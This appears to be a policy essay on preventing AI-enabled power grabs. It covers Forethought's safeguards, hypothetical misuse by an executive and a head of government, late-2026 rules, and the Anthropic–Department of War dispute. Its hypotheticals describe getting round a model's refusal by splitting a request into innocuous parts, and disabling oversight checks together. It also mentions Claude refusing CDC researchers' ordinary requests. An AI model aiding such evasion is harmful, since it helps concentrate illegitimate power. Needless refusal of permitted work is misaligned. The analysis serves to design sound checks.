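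Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures. It hopes that removing them will be harder if they impose little burden and people understand the reasons for them, and that some leaders won't consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity. It also recommends agreeing on the rules early, because even powerful people have reason to support them while nobody knows who will end up in control. That argument weakens over time, and the heads of the leading developers may already expect to be the ones the rules restrain.

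### Two requests to one unreleased model

A hypothetical developer has an unreleased model that gives much better strategic advice than anything on sale. It has adopted all the measures above, and its auditors and a committee of legislators can use the model too.

Suppose some of an AI company's directors want to release its model, but the chief executive would rather keep it in-house. He asks the model how to replace those directors before they vote. Under one of Forethought's suggested rules, a company's AI should not help executives undermine the board's ability to oversee them, so the model refuses. He then asks for harmless pieces of the plan, such as a summary of the voting rules and a list of candidates for the board. The model answers because each request looks like ordinary business.

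The executive could also ask for an unrestricted version of the model. Two colleagues must approve the request, but that check fails if he can dismiss them both. Log reviewers might recognise the pattern in his questions, but they may report to him or read the logs only after the vote. The auditors could ask the model what an executive in his position might do, and they would probably find the plan unless he had cut their computing time to save money.

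The number of checks matters less than whether one person can disable them together. If four checks each stop 80% of improper requests, and they fail independently, all four fail

0.2⁴ = 0.16%

of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that he can switch them all off at once, perhaps by replacing the staff who run them, the total chance of failure rises to just over 5%. A fifth check that he also controls would hardly reduce it.

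Suppose a head of government has a contract to use an advanced AI model and, six months before an election, asks which existing powers she could use against broadcasters that criticise her. Because the contract forbids partisan use, her staff describe the request as a review of how well the country enforces its broadcasting law. The model can't easily distinguish this request from a genuine review, because an honest regulator might ask the same question.

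The developer might notice that a leader's request is partisan and refuse it. The leader could then threaten to cancel the developer's other contracts, or take the request to another supplier. Buying from several suppliers protects the state against one company's secret loyalties, but it also makes it easier for a leader to find a company that will comply. A rule against partisan use would work better if it applied to every supplier.

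The legislative committee could read the logs, unless she classified them as secret or her party's members outvoted the rest. A court could block a particular fine or licence decision, but only after a broadcaster sued, and each decision might be legal on its own. The opposition's access might be the most useful check, because it could use the same model to predict her plan and warn the broadcasters. This would work only if she could not have the opposition's access withdrawn before the election.

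### What existed by late 2026

Existing rules and promises dealt mostly with accidents and dangerous outsiders, and neither request would clearly have broken any of them. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to monitor its models, have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check the monitoring, and appoint an independent committee of directors to receive the reports.

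The accord's monitoring applies during training as well as after release, so it covers internal models. But the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* is about cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems. None of the four promises limits who may consult a model or what an executive may ask it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, so a company could pick a lenient one. The directors' committee could still be useful if it chose to read the chief executive's logs.

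The outside assessors OpenAI announced in November come closer to Forethought's proposal because they work inside the company. They might learn of a powerful model before the public does. But if, as the critic Sydney Von Arx said, they can't read internal messages, they are unlikely to see a request like the chief executive's.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency office. It also protects employees who report such risks. But a catastrophic risk under the Act must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon, so advice on how to replace a board or silence a broadcaster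 would not count. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a similar approach.

Most duties under the European Union's AI Act begin when a product reaches the market. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that the Act borrows too much from product safety law. The paper says regulators look at particular uses after developers have already made the important choices, and pay too little attention to who controls the underlying models and infrastructure. The Act's preamble says its duties for general-purpose models do not apply to a developer's purely internal processes, provided these don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others. A chief executive's private AI adviser might qualify. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

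| Arrangement | Does it reach internal use? | Does it limit who gets access? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Yes, for safety risks | No |
| OpenAI's assessors | Yes, as far as OpenAI lets them look | No |
| California's Act | Yes, for catastrophic risks | No |
| EU AI Act | Only in some cases | No |

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose spreading checks among citizens, states, companies and AI systems. They treat AI systems as a fourth kind of actor because some already make important decisions with little human involvement, but they do not claim that AI is conscious or deserves rights. When the problem is privileged users, however, treating the model as a separate actor could distract attention from whoever controls it, such as the chief executive, who had the authority to ask for what the model did.

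### Anthropic and the Department of War

Forethought's report recommends contracts that let both the developer and the government veto dangerous uses, and considers them relatively easy to arrange. This recommendation has already had a serious test. Anthropic had such a contract with the US Defense Department, and Stead and Hobbs describe the dispute that followed as a "warning shot" for the dangers of concentrated power.

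The facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) are mostly undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

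On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

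Anthropic could not technically enforce its two restrictions or see directly how the department used Claude. Forethought had distinguished limits like these from terms that a developer enforces technically, which a government can't remove by itself. The contract let Anthropic object to a use it had heard about, but would not have stopped a secret one.

The government's case is partly democratic, because voters can remove a president but not Dario Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that control of military operations belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The case is also practical. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier that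 reserves control over lawful uses leaves the armed forces unsure whether they can rely on its product.

Amodei told the department in reply that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold travel, phone and purchase records that no human staff could read together, and a model could combine them in an afternoon. He also said that Claude was not reliable enough for combat without human control, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A promise to permit all lawful uses also lets the government decide what is lawful, at least until someone learns of a use and challenges it in court.

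### How the courts have ruled

Two courts reached different results because they considered different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but found that it had gone much further and that its actions did not suggest real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a danger, and the department kept negotiating with the company afterwards.

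On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate order. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it reasonable to worry that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The law did not require Anthropic to have intended harm, though the dissenting judge thought it did. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also found the order was a response to the contract dispute, not to Anthropic's public statements.

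Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that nothing in the record showed the agency was unhappy with the result. The refusal is therefore fairly weak evidence that the special government version would fail in combat. The government's broader worry is more reasonable, since nobody can be sure how a model will behave in a situation its developer never tested.

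Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create trouble for everyone who uses Anthropic's models in federal work. The ruling may also affect other developers. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, officials could now use a law mainly associated with hostile suppliers against an American company whose terms get in their way.

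On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

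The dispute has shown how expensive refusing can be, and a smaller developer would probably have signed. Anthropic's main agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence that the government's actions put contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars at risk.

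### Companies, governments and competitors

Whether a company should set limits on use depends partly on how much competition it has, because its right to refuse is easier to defend when customers can turn to other suppliers. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal could not have stopped the department from doing anything for long. It mainly caused delay and publicity, and made the department defend its position in public. But if Anthropic were years ahead of everyone else, the same refusal would effectively give an unelected executive a veto over national defence.

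Having several suppliers offers little protection if the government can ruin any that refuses, because they will all learn to say yes. Congress could settle the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons by writing limits on both into law. The limits would apply to every developer, and neither Amodei nor Hegseth could remove them alone. Passing such a law would take time, and it would need the president's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

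Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who criticised the June restrictions, joined a brief supporting Anthropic in March. He now works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, which studies how a free society could adapt to very powerful AI. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) sets out the team's principles, which Ball says are not official OpenAI positions. Under these principles, people should stay free to use AI as they choose, even if that means some loss of security and growth, and should answer for any misuse. Collective action should be limited to a few serious risks, the law should where possible help individuals and small organisations rather than centralise power, and human institutions should keep directing the world's affairs.

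Ball wants strong institutions that restrain one another, as the framers of the US Constitution did, rather than power spread as thinly as possible. By that standard, a company should be free to refuse a contract and a government should be free to buy elsewhere, but neither should be able to destroy the other for doing so. His principles offer less guidance on who should use a model that OpenAI keeps to itself, and OpenAI is one of the companies that any rule on this would restrain. He concedes that written promises alone won't be enough.

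Ball's last principle could conflict with Forethought's logs. He wants people to be able to trace an AI system's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or organisation, but he also wants people to be free to use AI anonymously in many settings. One way to reconcile the two is to apply more scrutiny to people with more privileged access. A student's questions to a public model could stay private, while a developer could record everything its chief executive asks an unreleased model.

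Safety rules may also protect large developers from competition. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports that critics feared a proposed slowdown among the largest companies would strengthen the leaders while smaller firms were still trying to catch up. Audits and reports could have the same effect because much of their cost is fixed. If complying costs $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, and one with $50 million spends 40%.

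California's law partly avoids this by applying its full set of duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The checks on privileged users could have a similar threshold, since a small company whose model is no better than its rivals' has no special access that it could abuse. The objection is more serious when a rule restricts who may build or use a powerful model. Officials who approve only companies with long safety records would mostly approve the companies that already lead.
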